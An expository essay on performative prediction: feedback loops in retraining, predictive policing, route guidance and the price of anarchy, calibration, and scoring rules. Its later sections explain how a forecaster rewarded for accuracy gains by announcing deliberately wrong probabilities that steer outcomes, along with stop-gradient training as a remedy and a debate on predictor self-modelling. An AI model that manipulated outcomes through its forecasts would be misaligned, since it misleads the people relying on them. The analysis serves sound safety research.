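Even a donor who follows the forecast almost completely ends up giving close to the original sum. If the cheque were for £300,000 and the slope 0.9, the forecast would settle on £299,990, and anyone who knew the donor's rule could add £10 to find the size of the cheque. The original story is the limiting case, in which the cheque has no weight.

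If this donor did not subtract £1, the forecast would settle on exactly £1,000,000 at any slope of at least 0 and below 1. Feedback therefore moves the forecast away from the cheque only by multiplying the donor's deduction. The multiplier is 1/(1 − β), where β is the slope, so it is 10 at a slope of 0.9 and 1,000 at a slope of 0.999.

The size of the deduction made no difference at a slope of 1, but it matters a great deal at slopes below 1. At a slope of 0.999, subtracting a penny would bring the settled forecast to £999,990, and subtracting £100 would bring it to £900,000. The forecast reaches zero once the deduction is at least (1 − β) times the cheque. A £1 deduction is enough only if the slope is within a millionth of 1, which is closer than even the laboratory markets with the strongest feedback are likely to come. But a donor who subtracted £100,000 would give nothing at a slope of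 0.9.

A forecaster may need a long time to discover what kind of donor this is. If the first forecast is £1,000,000, every donor in the table gives £999,999. After 1,000 rounds of updating, the forecast has fallen by £10 if the slope is 0.9, by £632 if it is 0.999 and by £1,000 if it is 1.

### Rankings and absolute numbers

Hardt uses the same reasoning for models that predict many things at once, such as the watch time of every video on a platform. Each video has its own background signal, which might reflect its quality, and all the videos have the same slope. Predictions for videos with signals of 2, 4 and 6 minutes settle at 4, 8 and 12 minutes if the slope is 0.5, and at 20, 40 and 60 minutes if it is 0.9. Their order and ratios stay the same because the feedback multiplies every signal by the same factor.

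Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and only 10% on its quality. If an item of quality q gets 0.1q + 0.9x clicks after a prediction of x, the prediction settles on 0.1q/(1 − 0.9), which equals q. The arithmetic is the same for a donor who averages the cheque and the forecast without subtracting anything.

Retraining can take many rounds to correct a wrong ranking. Suppose two items have qualities of 60 and 40, but the platform starts with predictions of 20 and 80. If each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, the better item doesn't overtake the worse one until the fourteenth round. A platform that retrained once a month would rank them wrongly for more than a year.

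When the slope is above 1, retraining can preserve an early mistake. Suppose the slope is 1.5. One video has a signal of 10 minutes and a first prediction of 15, while another has a signal of 12 and a first prediction of 10. Their next predictions are 32.5 and 27, then 58.75 and 52.5. Both predictions keep growing for as long as the formula holds, and the video with the weaker signal stays ahead.

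Hardt's remedy is the penalty on large predictions described earlier. A penalty of strength δ divides every prediction by 1 + δ, and the predictions settle on s/(1 + δ − β). With δ = 1, the predictions for the two videos settle at 20 and 24 minutes, in the right order regardless of the first predictions.

Hardt points out that a platform that knows β can multiply the penalized predictions, which are too low, by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β) to get the stable ones for the original problem. For these videos, however, the multiplier is −1, so the converted predictions are −20 and −24 minutes, which are impossible and put the videos in the wrong order. When the slope is above 1, only the penalized predictions preserve the ranking.

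If a platform needs only a ranking, it can instead rescale the list of predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this turns the arrow towards the signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless the arrow starts in exactly the opposite direction. For example, if the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal and the arrow starts at a right angle to the signal, the angle between them is below 12 degrees after 22 rounds.

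### Recovering the signal

The two-update shortcut described earlier gives the signal as well as the settled forecast. Suppose the music site announces 0, 10 and 19 for similar songs in successive weeks, where each forecast after the first is the previous week's outcome. The slope is then 9/10, the signal is 10 − 0.9 × 0, or 10, and the settled forecast is 100. Ordinary updating would take 44 rounds to get within one unit of 100.

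When feedback is strong, a small chance difference in the data can greatly change the calculated settled forecast. If chance had raised the third number from 19 to 19.5, the estimated slope would be 0.95 and the settled forecast would be 200. At 20, the slope would be 1 and there would be no settled forecast. The estimate of the signal would still be 10 in both cases, because here it depends only on the first two numbers.

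Recovering the signal doesn't reveal the default, because a forecast of zero may put off listeners who would have tried a song if the site had published no forecast.

### When items respond differently

The ranking can change if some items respond more strongly to their forecasts than others. Hardt shows that each item's forecast then settles on its own signal divided by one minus its own slope. Suppose an established singer's song has a signal of 10 and an unknown singer's song has a signal of 6. The established singer's song has a slope of only 0.5, because fans will download it whatever the site predicts, while the unknown singer's song has a slope of 0.9. The forecasts settle on 20 and 60, so the song with the weaker signal ends up with a forecast three times as high.

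A penalty can reduce this distortion too. With δ equal to 1, the forecasts settle on 10/1.5 and 6/1.1, or about 6.7 and 5.5, which puts the established singer's song ahead again. For these two songs, any δ above 0.5 restores this order. As the penalty grows, the differences between slopes matter less and the order approaches that of the signals, but the forecasts fall further below the actual downloads. The site could also use two updates to estimate each song's slope separately.

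### Data that the forecast doesn't affect

Part of a forecaster's data may come from people who never saw the forecast. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside the feedback loop. They prove that this multiplies the strength of the feedback by 1 − α, so retraining can settle even when the response to the forecast would be too strong without the outside data.

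Predictions grow without limit for the video whose average watch time is 10 + 1.5x minutes after a prediction of x. Now suppose half its viewers come from links that friends send them, and watch for 20 minutes whatever the platform predicts. The overall average is then 15 + 0.75x, and the prediction settles on 60 minutes. If those viewers watched for 21 minutes, it would settle on 62.

Outside facts can also change. Retraining then adds error compared with always using the current stable model, and Lee and Zrnic's bound on that extra error grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Strong feedback increases the error. If the slope is 0.9 and the signal rises by 1 each round, the stable forecast rises by 10 each round, and the announced forecast ends up about 100 behind it, or ten rounds of growth.

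Hardt applies a similar mixture to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human text, an idealized model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth each round, whereas a model trained only on its own text gets no closer.

### A lean of one per cent

A small background fact can also push a forecast to an extreme. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed an example in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019). The Predict-O-Matic is an all-purpose prediction machine in a story by Abram Demski, another AI researcher.

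Kosoy's machine names a single outcome instead of giving a probability. She argued that this is the sensible design for questions with too many possible answers to list, such as what the next president will say at the inauguration. Her simplified version has only two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens.

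The machine doesn't know that its predictions matter. It assumes that B has some fixed chance of happening, estimates that chance from experience, and predicts B with the same frequency. If it predicts B a fraction f of the time, B happens a fraction

f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.99f

of the time. The signal is 0.01 and the slope is 0.99, so the frequency settles on 0.01/0.01, or 1. The machine ends up always predicting B, and B always happens.

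The background fact determines the direction here, because a lean towards A would have taken the frequency to zero. The extreme result also requires that predictions of B never fail. The frequency would settle on one half if they also failed 1% of the time, and on about 91% if they failed 0.1% of the time.

Kosoy's claim is about the limit, and a machine that learns from its whole history would approach that limit very slowly. Its average distance from 1 shrinks roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.01. Halving that distance would take about 2¹⁰⁰ (a 31-digit number) times as many rounds. A machine that used only the frequency from the latest large batch of predictions would halve it in 69 batches.

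Ensign, Friedler and colleagues found a similar result in a mathematical model of police patrols (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, 2017). Each day, one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes on record there. Any crime the officer finds goes on that area's record. The forecast changes which crimes the police see, but not how much crime happens.

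If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to the first area and an 11% chance in the second, the model eventually sends all patrols to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random. When each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, so the records may never show that the areas are the same.

Ensign and colleagues then added crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the officer goes. The table applies their formula to areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, assuming that reports reflect those rates. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give the first area 47.6% of them.

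| Weight on residents' reports | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Giving reports a weight of 10% removes most of the distortion. Real reports would help less if residents of one area were more willing to call the police than residents of the other.

### Curved responses and jumps

The formula s/(1 − β) applies to straight-line responses, but Hardt shows that some curved responses become straight on a different scale. One such scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. Suppose the log-odds of an event are a signal of 0.2 plus 0.9 times the log-odds of the forecast. After a forecast of 50%, the event has a 55% chance, but repeated updating takes the log-odds to 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2, which is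 a chance of 88%. An event with a signal of −0.2 would have a 45% chance after the same forecast and would settle at 12%.

With other curves, a small change in the background can make the settled forecast jump. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper that starts with a forecast of 10% stays there. If worse economic conditions added 5 percentage points to the chance of a run, whatever the forecast, updating would raise the forecast from 10% to about 24%. If they added 5.5 points, the low self-confirming forecast would no longer exist, and updating would raise the forecast to 100%.

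When the response jumps, a change in the background can leave forecasts with no value to settle on. Farina and Perdomo note that such jumps occur in medicine when doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30% and treatment halves the risk. For a patient whose untreated risk is 28%, a forecast of 28% is correct. If the untreated risk is 32%, no forecast is correct, because the threshold lies between the treated and untreated risks, as with the school's cutoff. Repeatedly updated forecasts would alternate between 32% and 16%, and each would be wrong by 16 points.

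## Is there a limit to how bad the settled value can be?

A settled forecast can be bad for the people it affects, or it can be bad as a forecast. In Armstrong's perverse donor example, a forecast of zero is perfectly accurate but leaves the recipient with nothing. Other settled forecasts fit the outcomes they produce, but have larger errors than a different forecast would have had if it had been announced. Traffic researchers have worked out how much the people affected can lose, and machine learning researchers have worked out how much accuracy a forecaster can lose.

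### Travel-time forecasts that drivers act on

Suppose a navigation service announces how long every road will take, and all drivers choose the route with the shortest forecast time. If the forecasts turn out to be right, no driver could have saved time by switching routes, so traffic is in a Nash equilibrium.

Bottom (2000), in *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, calls guidance consistent if the forecasts behind it still hold after drivers react to it. He breaks the problem into three steps. Forecast road conditions determine the messages, the messages determine which routes drivers take, and the routes determine the actual conditions. When guidance is consistent, the actual conditions match the forecast, so the forecast is a fixed point of the three steps combined.

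Inconsistent guidance can be worse than none. *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* describes a congestion warning that sends large numbers of drivers to a parallel road with less capacity, while the original road stays clear. But an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows that consistent guidance can also leave drivers with slow journeys.

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, describes two roads between the same two places. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers use it. Suppose drivers take the narrow road unless the forecast for it is longer than 60 minutes. If the forecast is 30 minutes, everyone takes the narrow road and the trip takes 60. If the forecast is 70 minutes, nobody takes it, so that forecast is wrong too. The only correct forecast is 60 minutes,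 and everyone then spends an hour on the narrow road.

If half the drivers took each road, those on the narrow road would arrive in 30 minutes and the others would still need 60. The average would fall to 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off. When a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average is 60(1 − x + x²) minutes, which is never more than 60. The only correct forecast therefore leads to the worst possible average, 60 minutes.

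### The price of anarchy

In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed measuring such losses by dividing the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. Computer scientists now call this ratio the price of anarchy. In Pigou's example, it is 60/45, or 4/3.

The definition refers to the worst equilibrium because a game can have several. In the journal version of their paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) consider users who send data over two identical links, and they judge each outcome by the load on the busier link. If two users each send one unit and pick a link at random, they pick the same link half the time, and the average load on the busier link is 1.5. Neither user can gain by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. Using separate links is also an equilibrium, with a load of 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that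 the ratio for two identical links never exceeds 3/2 for any number of users.

For road traffic, the choice of equilibrium matters less. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and that the delay on each road changes continuously with traffic and never falls as traffic increases. All equilibria then have the same total travel time. They prove that if the delay on every road is a straight-line function of traffic, the total at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total in any road network. Pigou's two roads reach this limit.

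Larger losses are possible if delay rises more steeply. Suppose the narrow road takes xᵖ hours instead of x hours. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium, and everyone still needs an hour. With a share x on the narrow road, the average in hours is

1 − x + xᵖ⁺¹,

which is lowest when (p + 1)xᵖ = 1. As p rises, the narrow road stays fast until it is almost full, so diverting a few drivers saves the rest more time.

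| Delay rises as | Best share on the narrow road | Best average time | Average at equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.33 |
| x² | 58% | 36.9 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.63 |
| x⁴ | 67% | 27.9 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.15 |
| x¹⁰ | 79% | 17.1 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.51 |
| x¹⁰⁰ | 95% | 3.3 minutes | 60 minutes | 18.3 |

The ratio has no upper limit, because the best average approaches zero as p grows. But for any fixed p there is a limit. Roughgarden proved that if delays are polynomials of degree p or lower with no negative coefficients, no network, however complicated, has a higher price of anarchy than these two roads.

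So a correct travel-time forecast can be arbitrarily bad for drivers only if travel time can respond arbitrarily sharply to traffic. Anyone who can rule out very steep responses can calculate the worst possible loss. Similarly, in Almost Free Lunches, the players can't lose more than the largest sum they are allowed to name.

Roughgarden and Tardos also found a limit that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. The total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the lowest possible total for twice as many drivers. In the last row of the table, the best routing for twice as many drivers would put about half of them on the wide road, and their total travel time would be about 5% higher than at the original equilibrium.

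### How large the losses are in practice

Estimates for real traffic are much lower than the table's extremes. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) mentions an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy in Singapore. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) notes that for many natural delay functions, this ratio approaches 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy.

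Pigou's roads show why. If traffic fell by half, everyone could take the narrow road in 30 minutes, and no other split would lower the average travel time. If traffic rose tenfold, nine tenths of the drivers would take the wide road at equilibrium, and rerouting the rest would cut total travel time by only 2.5%. *When is selfish routing bad?* also constructs an exception to this pattern, a network in which routing stays inefficient in both very light and very heavy traffic.

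The price of anarchy compares the equilibrium with the best possible routing, not with what would happen without forecasts, so a high value does not show that forecasts caused the harm. Commuters who have learned from experience that the narrow road is never slower may all be using it already, in which case publishing a correct forecast would change nothing.

Forecasts can do damage if they draw attention to a route that few people knew. A network that Roughgarden and Tardos take from the mathematician Dietrich Braess can illustrate this. Drivers have two routes into a city, each with a bridge and a stretch of motorway. The bridge comes first on one route and last on the other. Crossing a bridge takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of all drivers who use it, and each motorway stretch always takes 60 minutes. If half the drivers take each route, each trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

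Now suppose a back street connects the two bridges and takes almost no time to drive, but nobody knows about it until a navigation service includes it. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges in 60 minutes. Others follow until everyone takes this route, and the trip then takes 120 minutes. Going back to the motorway wouldn't save anyone time, since one crowded bridge and one motorway stretch also take 120 minutes. The service's forecast is now correct, but every driver's trip takes half an hour longer than it did before the service existed.

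### Looking for consistent guidance

A navigation service can search for consistent forecasts in a simulation before it publishes anything. Bottom tested a method called successive averages, which moves the forecast towards the simulated outcome by a smaller fraction each round. Armstrong's cautious recipient, who forecasts the average of all past gifts, follows the same rule. In Bottom's tests on a small network with moderate randomness, the method always found a fixed point, and also averaging the successive forecasts usually sped up the search.

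Wunderlich, Kaufman and Smith describe an earlier route guidance system in *Link Travel Time Prediction for Decentralized Route Guidance Architectures*. It simulated traffic, worked out the fastest routes from the simulated travel times, and repeated both steps until the times stopped changing. When fewer than 30% of vehicles received guidance, it did better than methods that used only current conditions. Above 30%, it sometimes did worse, and sometimes cycled between sets of routes without settling.

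In a simulation of Troy, Michigan, guided drivers lost their advantage over unguided ones when about half of all vehicles had guidance. At 80%, guided drivers had slightly longer trips than drivers who ignored current traffic. That could not happen if the forecasts were accurate. The system recorded each travel time when a vehicle left a stretch of road but treated it as the time for vehicles just entering. The resulting forecasts lagged behind conditions, and further rounds repeated the same error.

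Correcting the lag completely made things worse because the system then always ended in a cycle. The system gave the same route to all guided vehicles with the same position, destination and departure time, so a small change in forecast times could reroute a whole group at once. Wunderlich and his co-authors found that a partial correction worked. In a test with two parallel roads, where half of the roughly 2,500 vehicles had guidance, the forecasts still settled after a 70% correction. Travel times improved by 6% for guided drivers and by 12% for traffic as a whole.

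The original system had settled on forecasts that agreed with its own records but not with what drivers experienced. Better records can fix that problem, but a forecaster can lose accuracy even with perfect records, because some forecasts make the outcome harder to predict.

### Calibrated forecasts can always be found

A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Multicalibration also requires this within chosen groups, such as the pupils of each school. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently find multicalibrated forecasts no matter how its forecasts affect the outcomes, provided the outcomes stay within fixed limits and the calibration tests are of a suitable kind.

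One algorithm that achieves this dates from 2005. Before each forecast, it considers every number it could announce. For each one it adds up its past errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, and gives more weight to errors from similar forecasts. A positive sum means that forecasts near that number have been too low. The algorithm then follows three rules:

- If the sum is zero or positive at 100%, it announces 100%.
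- Otherwise, if the sum is zero or negative at 0%, it announces 0%.
- Otherwise the sum changes sign somewhere in between, and the algorithm finds a number where it is zero by repeatedly halving the range.

Since past errors near the announced number cancel out, the next outcome can't reinforce an existing imbalance, whatever it is. The average imbalance over n rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds halve it. At the end, the forecaster picks a round at random and uses the forecasting rule from it.

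Unlike the existence proofs of 1954, Perdomo's result includes a method for finding the forecasts and covers responses that jump at a cutoff.

### Calibrated forecasts can be nearly the least accurate

Perdomo also constructed a case in which calibration is a poor guide to accuracy. If the forecast p is one half or less, the event's chance is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, the chance is p − 0.01. Any single forecast therefore misses the true chance by one percentage point.

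A forecaster can get around this by choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher number, such as 50.1%. The event then has a 51% chance after the lower forecast and a 49.1% chance after the higher one, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. Each forecast, checked separately, is still off by about one point. But a test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike can't detect this error, and Perdomo's forecaster is calibrated in that sense.

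| Announced forecast | Chance of the event | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.193 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 |

The calibrated forecaster has an average squared error of about 0.25, the same as that of someone who forecasts 50% for every toss of a fair coin. Always announcing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01. The largest error any fixed forecast can have is 0.2501, at 49% and 51%, so the calibrated forecasts are almost as inaccurate as possible.

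Repeated updating leads to the same result. A forecaster who starts at 0% sees the event happen 1% of the time, announces 1%, then sees it happen 2% of the time, and so on, reaching 50% after 50 updates. The forecasts then alternate between 50% and 51%. Each update responds to a real error of one percentage point, but together the updates raise the squared error from 0.01 to 0.25.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning fits the current data better, and steering changes the data so that they are easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster is announcing 50% and considers switching to 0%. On the current data, where the event happens 51% of the time, the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, so retraining would not make the switch. But announcing 0% also makes the event rare, which lowers the error from 0.51 to 0.01.

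This loss has a limit when measured as a difference between average squared errors, but not when measured as their ratio. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast that equals the true chance never has an average squared error above 0.25, so its error can't exceed the best forecast's by more than that. But if every forecast missed by 0.1 of a percentage point instead of one point, forecasting 0% would have an error of 0.001, and the calibrated forecasts' error would be 250 times as large.

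It is also debatable whether 50% is a bad forecast here. It misses the true chance by one point, as 0% does. Forecasting 0% scores better only because it makes the event almost impossible, and 100% scores equally well because it makes the event almost certain. If the event is a bank failure, depositors care a great deal whether the forecaster picks 0% or 100%, but the squared error is the same.

### Retraining towards the worst model

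Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the gap between a stable model and the best one can be as large as one likes under other measures of error. In a simple version of their example, a model consists of one number θ between −10 and 10, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is

(θ − z)² − z².

Retraining treats the outcome as fixed, so the second term is a constant and the best fit is θ = z. A model that starts at 8 moves to 6, then 4.5, then about 3.4, and approaches zero. With the model's effect on the outcome included, however, the loss is −0.5θ². It rises from −32 to −18 after the first update and is highest at the stable model, where it is zero, so every round of retraining makes the result worse. The best models are at the ends of the range, with a loss of −50. If the range ran from −100 to 100, their loss would be −5,000.

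The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models doesn't help here, because it allows a distance of 15 and no model is more than 10 away from zero.

The stable model correctly predicts an outcome of exactly zero. It does badly because the term −z² rewards outcomes far from zero, and retraining doesn't account for that reward. With squared error alone, zero would be the best model as well as the stable one. The example therefore applies to forecasters who care about the outcome as well as predicting it, such as a platform that wants to both predict and increase watch time.

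Retraining can settle on the worst model even when feedback is weak enough to guarantee convergence. The convergence theorem requires εM/γ to be below 1, and in this example εM/γ equals the feedback slope, 0.75. Miller and colleagues found a second threshold at 0.5. Up to that point, if the data respond regularly enough, the loss is convex even after counting the model's effects on the data, so a forecaster can find the best model by taking small steps downhill. Above it, convexity is no longer guaranteed. In the example, a slope of 0.4 would make the loss 0.2θ² and retraining would lead to the best model, while a slope of 0.6 would make the loss −0.2θ² and retraining would lead to the worst.

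## Would a forecaster rewarded for accuracy choose a self-confirming value?

A forecaster who updates repeatedly takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. A forecaster who understands how outcomes respond to forecasts can instead work out what each possible forecast would cause and announce the one that will score best. The two often end up with different numbers, even if both are rewarded only for accuracy.

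### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

One common way to reward a probability forecast is the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared error used for the bank forecasts. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The average error again splits into the squared gap and the spread, so for a forecast p and a true chance q the average score is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

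If the forecast has no influence on q, the forecaster can change only the middle term, and the best choice is p = q. A scoring rule is proper if forecasting p = q gives the best average score when the forecast has no influence, and strictly proper if every other forecast then gives a lower average score. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers use its negative as the training loss for language models.

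Most research on these rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper on the subject listed this among its assumptions.

### A gain from being slightly wrong

Suppose a trusted website announces the chance that a charity appeal will reach its target, and donors are more willing to join an appeal that looks likely to succeed. With no forecast, 60% of such appeals succeed. If the website forecasts x, the chance becomes 52.5% + 0.25x, so the only self-confirming forecast is 70%.

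| Announced forecast | Chance of success that follows | Lost to inaccuracy | Lost to unpredictability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.7750 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.7900 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.7950 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.7900 |

A forecaster who starts at 60% and updates on past outcomes announces 67.5%, then 69.4%, and settles on 70%. A forecaster who maximizes the score announces 80%, knowing that the real chance will be 72.5%. The 80% forecast is less accurate, but it raises the chance of success from 70% to 72.5%, and a more certain event is easier to score well on.

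A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would move away from the self-confirming forecast. The loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, so a small first step adds very little to it. Moving from the self-confirming 70% to 71% adds 0.00006 to the loss from inaccuracy and reduces the loss from unpredictability by 0.00101. The forecaster keeps moving until a further step would add as much loss as it removes.

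*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 post that Oesterheld and colleagues later developed into their paper, explains the same incentive with a betting market. A trader buying contracts that pay $1 if an event happens will normally stop when the price reaches the trader's own estimate of the event's probability. But suppose the trader already holds 100 contracts, and buying one more at a loss of 5 cents would make the event one percentage point more likely. That would raise the expected value of the 100 contracts by $1, so the trader buys, and the price no longer matches the trader's estimate. One reader of the post thought this might explain why people tend to be overconfident, if confidence helps them succeed.

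### How often the honest forecast loses

The charity example uses one scoring rule, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem in every case. For any such rule, and any value strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function under which that value is the only self-confirming forecast but a different forecast scores better.

The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, so that g(x) = x. Every strictly proper rule scores some of these correct forecasts higher on average than others. The proof then tilts the line slightly, so that it crosses the diagonal only at the chosen value. A small enough tilt hardly changes the scores, so a forecast that scored higher before the tilt still does. For example, with the quadratic score, a chosen value of 50% and a slope of 0.9, announcing 50% scores 0.75 on average, while announcing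 90% leads to a chance of 86% and scores 0.878 on average.

These cases are typical. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability is zero that a self-confirming forecast between 0% and 100% also earns the best score. It could do so only if the curve were flat at exactly that point, or if the point were where the scoring rule gives correct forecasts their lowest score, which is 50% for the quadratic score.

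Fines for dishonesty may not help either. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds a fine that the forecaster pays if somebody discovers a misreport. In its model, honestly reporting the event's probability still never maximizes a strictly proper score unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. However large the fine, the expected fine for a tiny misreport is tiny, like the loss from inaccuracy in the charity example.

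### The scoring rule can favour an outcome

When several forecasts are self-confirming, the quadratic and logarithmic scores favour whichever is furthest from 50%. Self-confirming forecasts of 10% and 90% therefore tie, even if a bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecaster who maximizes the quadratic score would not choose a self-confirming forecast. By their formula, announcing a 100% chance of a run scores best, although a run then happens 94.6% of the time.

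Other proper rules explicitly reward one outcome. For example, a rule could add a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score whenever the event happens. If the forecaster can't affect the event, the forecast has no effect on the bonus, so honesty is still best and the rule is still proper. If the forecaster can affect the event, the bonus is a reason to make it happen. In the charity example, the best forecast under this rule is 100%. If the bonus is for failed appeals instead, the best forecast is 55%. Both rules, like the quadratic score without a bonus, would lead to the same honest forecast of tomorrow's weather, but their best forecasts for the appeal differ from each other, from the 80% that is best without a bonus, and from the self-confirming 70%.

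### How large the error can be

With the quadratic score, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

x − g(x) = β(x − ½),

where β is the feedback slope at x. The forecast overstates or understates the chance by the slope times its own distance from 50%. For the charity this is 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 percentage points. Since no forecast is more than 50 points from the middle, the error can never exceed half the steepest slope, which at a slope of 0.25 means 12.5 points. If the slope stays below 1, the distance from the self-confirming forecast is at most β/(2(1 − β)), or about 17 points here.

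The logarithmic score roughly halves the limit on the error, to about 0.22 times the slope. A forecaster rewarded by this score would announce about 77% for the appeal, when the real chance is 72%. The score also gives an unlimited penalty for a wrong forecast of 0% or 100%, whereas the quadratic score often makes such extreme forecasts the best choice.

In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors reach these limits for slopes up to one half. At steeper slopes, the largest errors shrink because the response comes close to the diagonal, so every forecast is nearly correct, and because forecasts must stay between 0% and 100%.

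They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated responses, of which 948 finished within the time limit. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones, so wrongly shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another counts as about 0.1. The average error was 0.1, with half of the errors above 0.076 and a quarter above 0.138. The forecasts were on average 0.152 away from the self-confirming ones. The error depended more on where the self-confirming forecast lay than on how strongly the outcome responded. Real audiences may react much less than these random responses, or in more complicated ways.

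For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows an upper limit on the slope can make the error as small as desired by using a rule whose payments grow exponentially with the forecast. With a slope of 0.25, a suitable rule would keep the error within one point, and the forecaster would announce 71.3% for the appeal when the chance is 70.3%.

This precision makes the penalties for misreporting very uneven. Under that rule, a misreport that costs the forecaster a penny when the true chance is 25% costs more than £2,600 when it is 75%. A person would have little reason to take care when the chance is low, and an AI system trained this way might forecast badly there. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also still rewards some self-confirming forecasts more than others.

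With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however impractical, can keep the error below a certain size for every response of the permitted strength. When the forecast's influence is weak, this limit shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

If better rules can't remove the incentive, the training method might. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) examines this possibility. Machine learning systems improve by following a gradient, which shows how a small change to the system would change its score. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat part of that calculation as constant, in this case the chance of the event, even though the forecast affects it.

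For the quadratic score, the full gradient is

2(g(x) − x) + β(2x − 1).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true chance, and the second rewards making the event more predictable. A stop-gradient deletes the second term. The first term is zero only when g(x) = x, so training with a stop-gradient can settle between 0% and 100% only at a self-confirming forecast. For a charity forecast of 80%, the two terms are −0.15 and +0.15, which cancel, so a forecaster who follows the full gradient stays there. Without the second term, the forecast moves back down to 70%.

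Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a version of the game between forecaster and audience in which both players are parts of one system. One chooses the forecast, and the other updates the system's beliefs to account for it.

Ordinary training often has this effect without anyone intending it. If a system announces a forecast, waits for the outcome and adjusts the forecast towards it, the outcome enters the calculation as a plain 0 or 1, with no record of how the forecast influenced it. Other methods do include that influence. A system that tries different forecasts and learns the average score of each will arrive at 80% for the appeal. Developers could also include it by accident if they compared many training procedures and kept the one with the best total score, because procedures that steer outcomes would tend to score higher.

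Markets can produce a similar result. Oesterheld and colleagues modelled a prediction market and found that its price ends up close to a self-confirming forecast if each trader has little weight. A small trader can hardly move the price, so they gain little from trying to influence the event.

Forecasts trained with a stop-gradient are honest but can still have bad consequences. The starting point can determine which self-confirming forecast the system reaches, as it can with repeated updating. Treutlein and Hudson consider it safer to ask the system only about things it can't influence.

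### Does a predictor need a model of itself?

A system can maximize its score by steering outcomes only if it represents the link between its forecast and the outcome. In the 2019 discussion of the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional all-purpose prediction machine, John_Maxwell argued that a predictor would not represent this link by default. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that machine like any other object. He compared it to a neuroscientist studying brains, who gets no special knowledge of them from having one. A predictor also can't use its own forecast as an input, because it hasn't made the forecast yet. Maxwell thought somebody would have to build in the extra step of checking whether a forecast would still be accurate after it was published.

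Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a system that learned about itself from its data would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes forecasts and once in its representation of the world. Using the machinery for both would be simpler, and the system would then in effect identify the system represented there as itself. Maxwell replied that training data rarely describe the system being trained. He thought the argument was like expecting a file compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own code.

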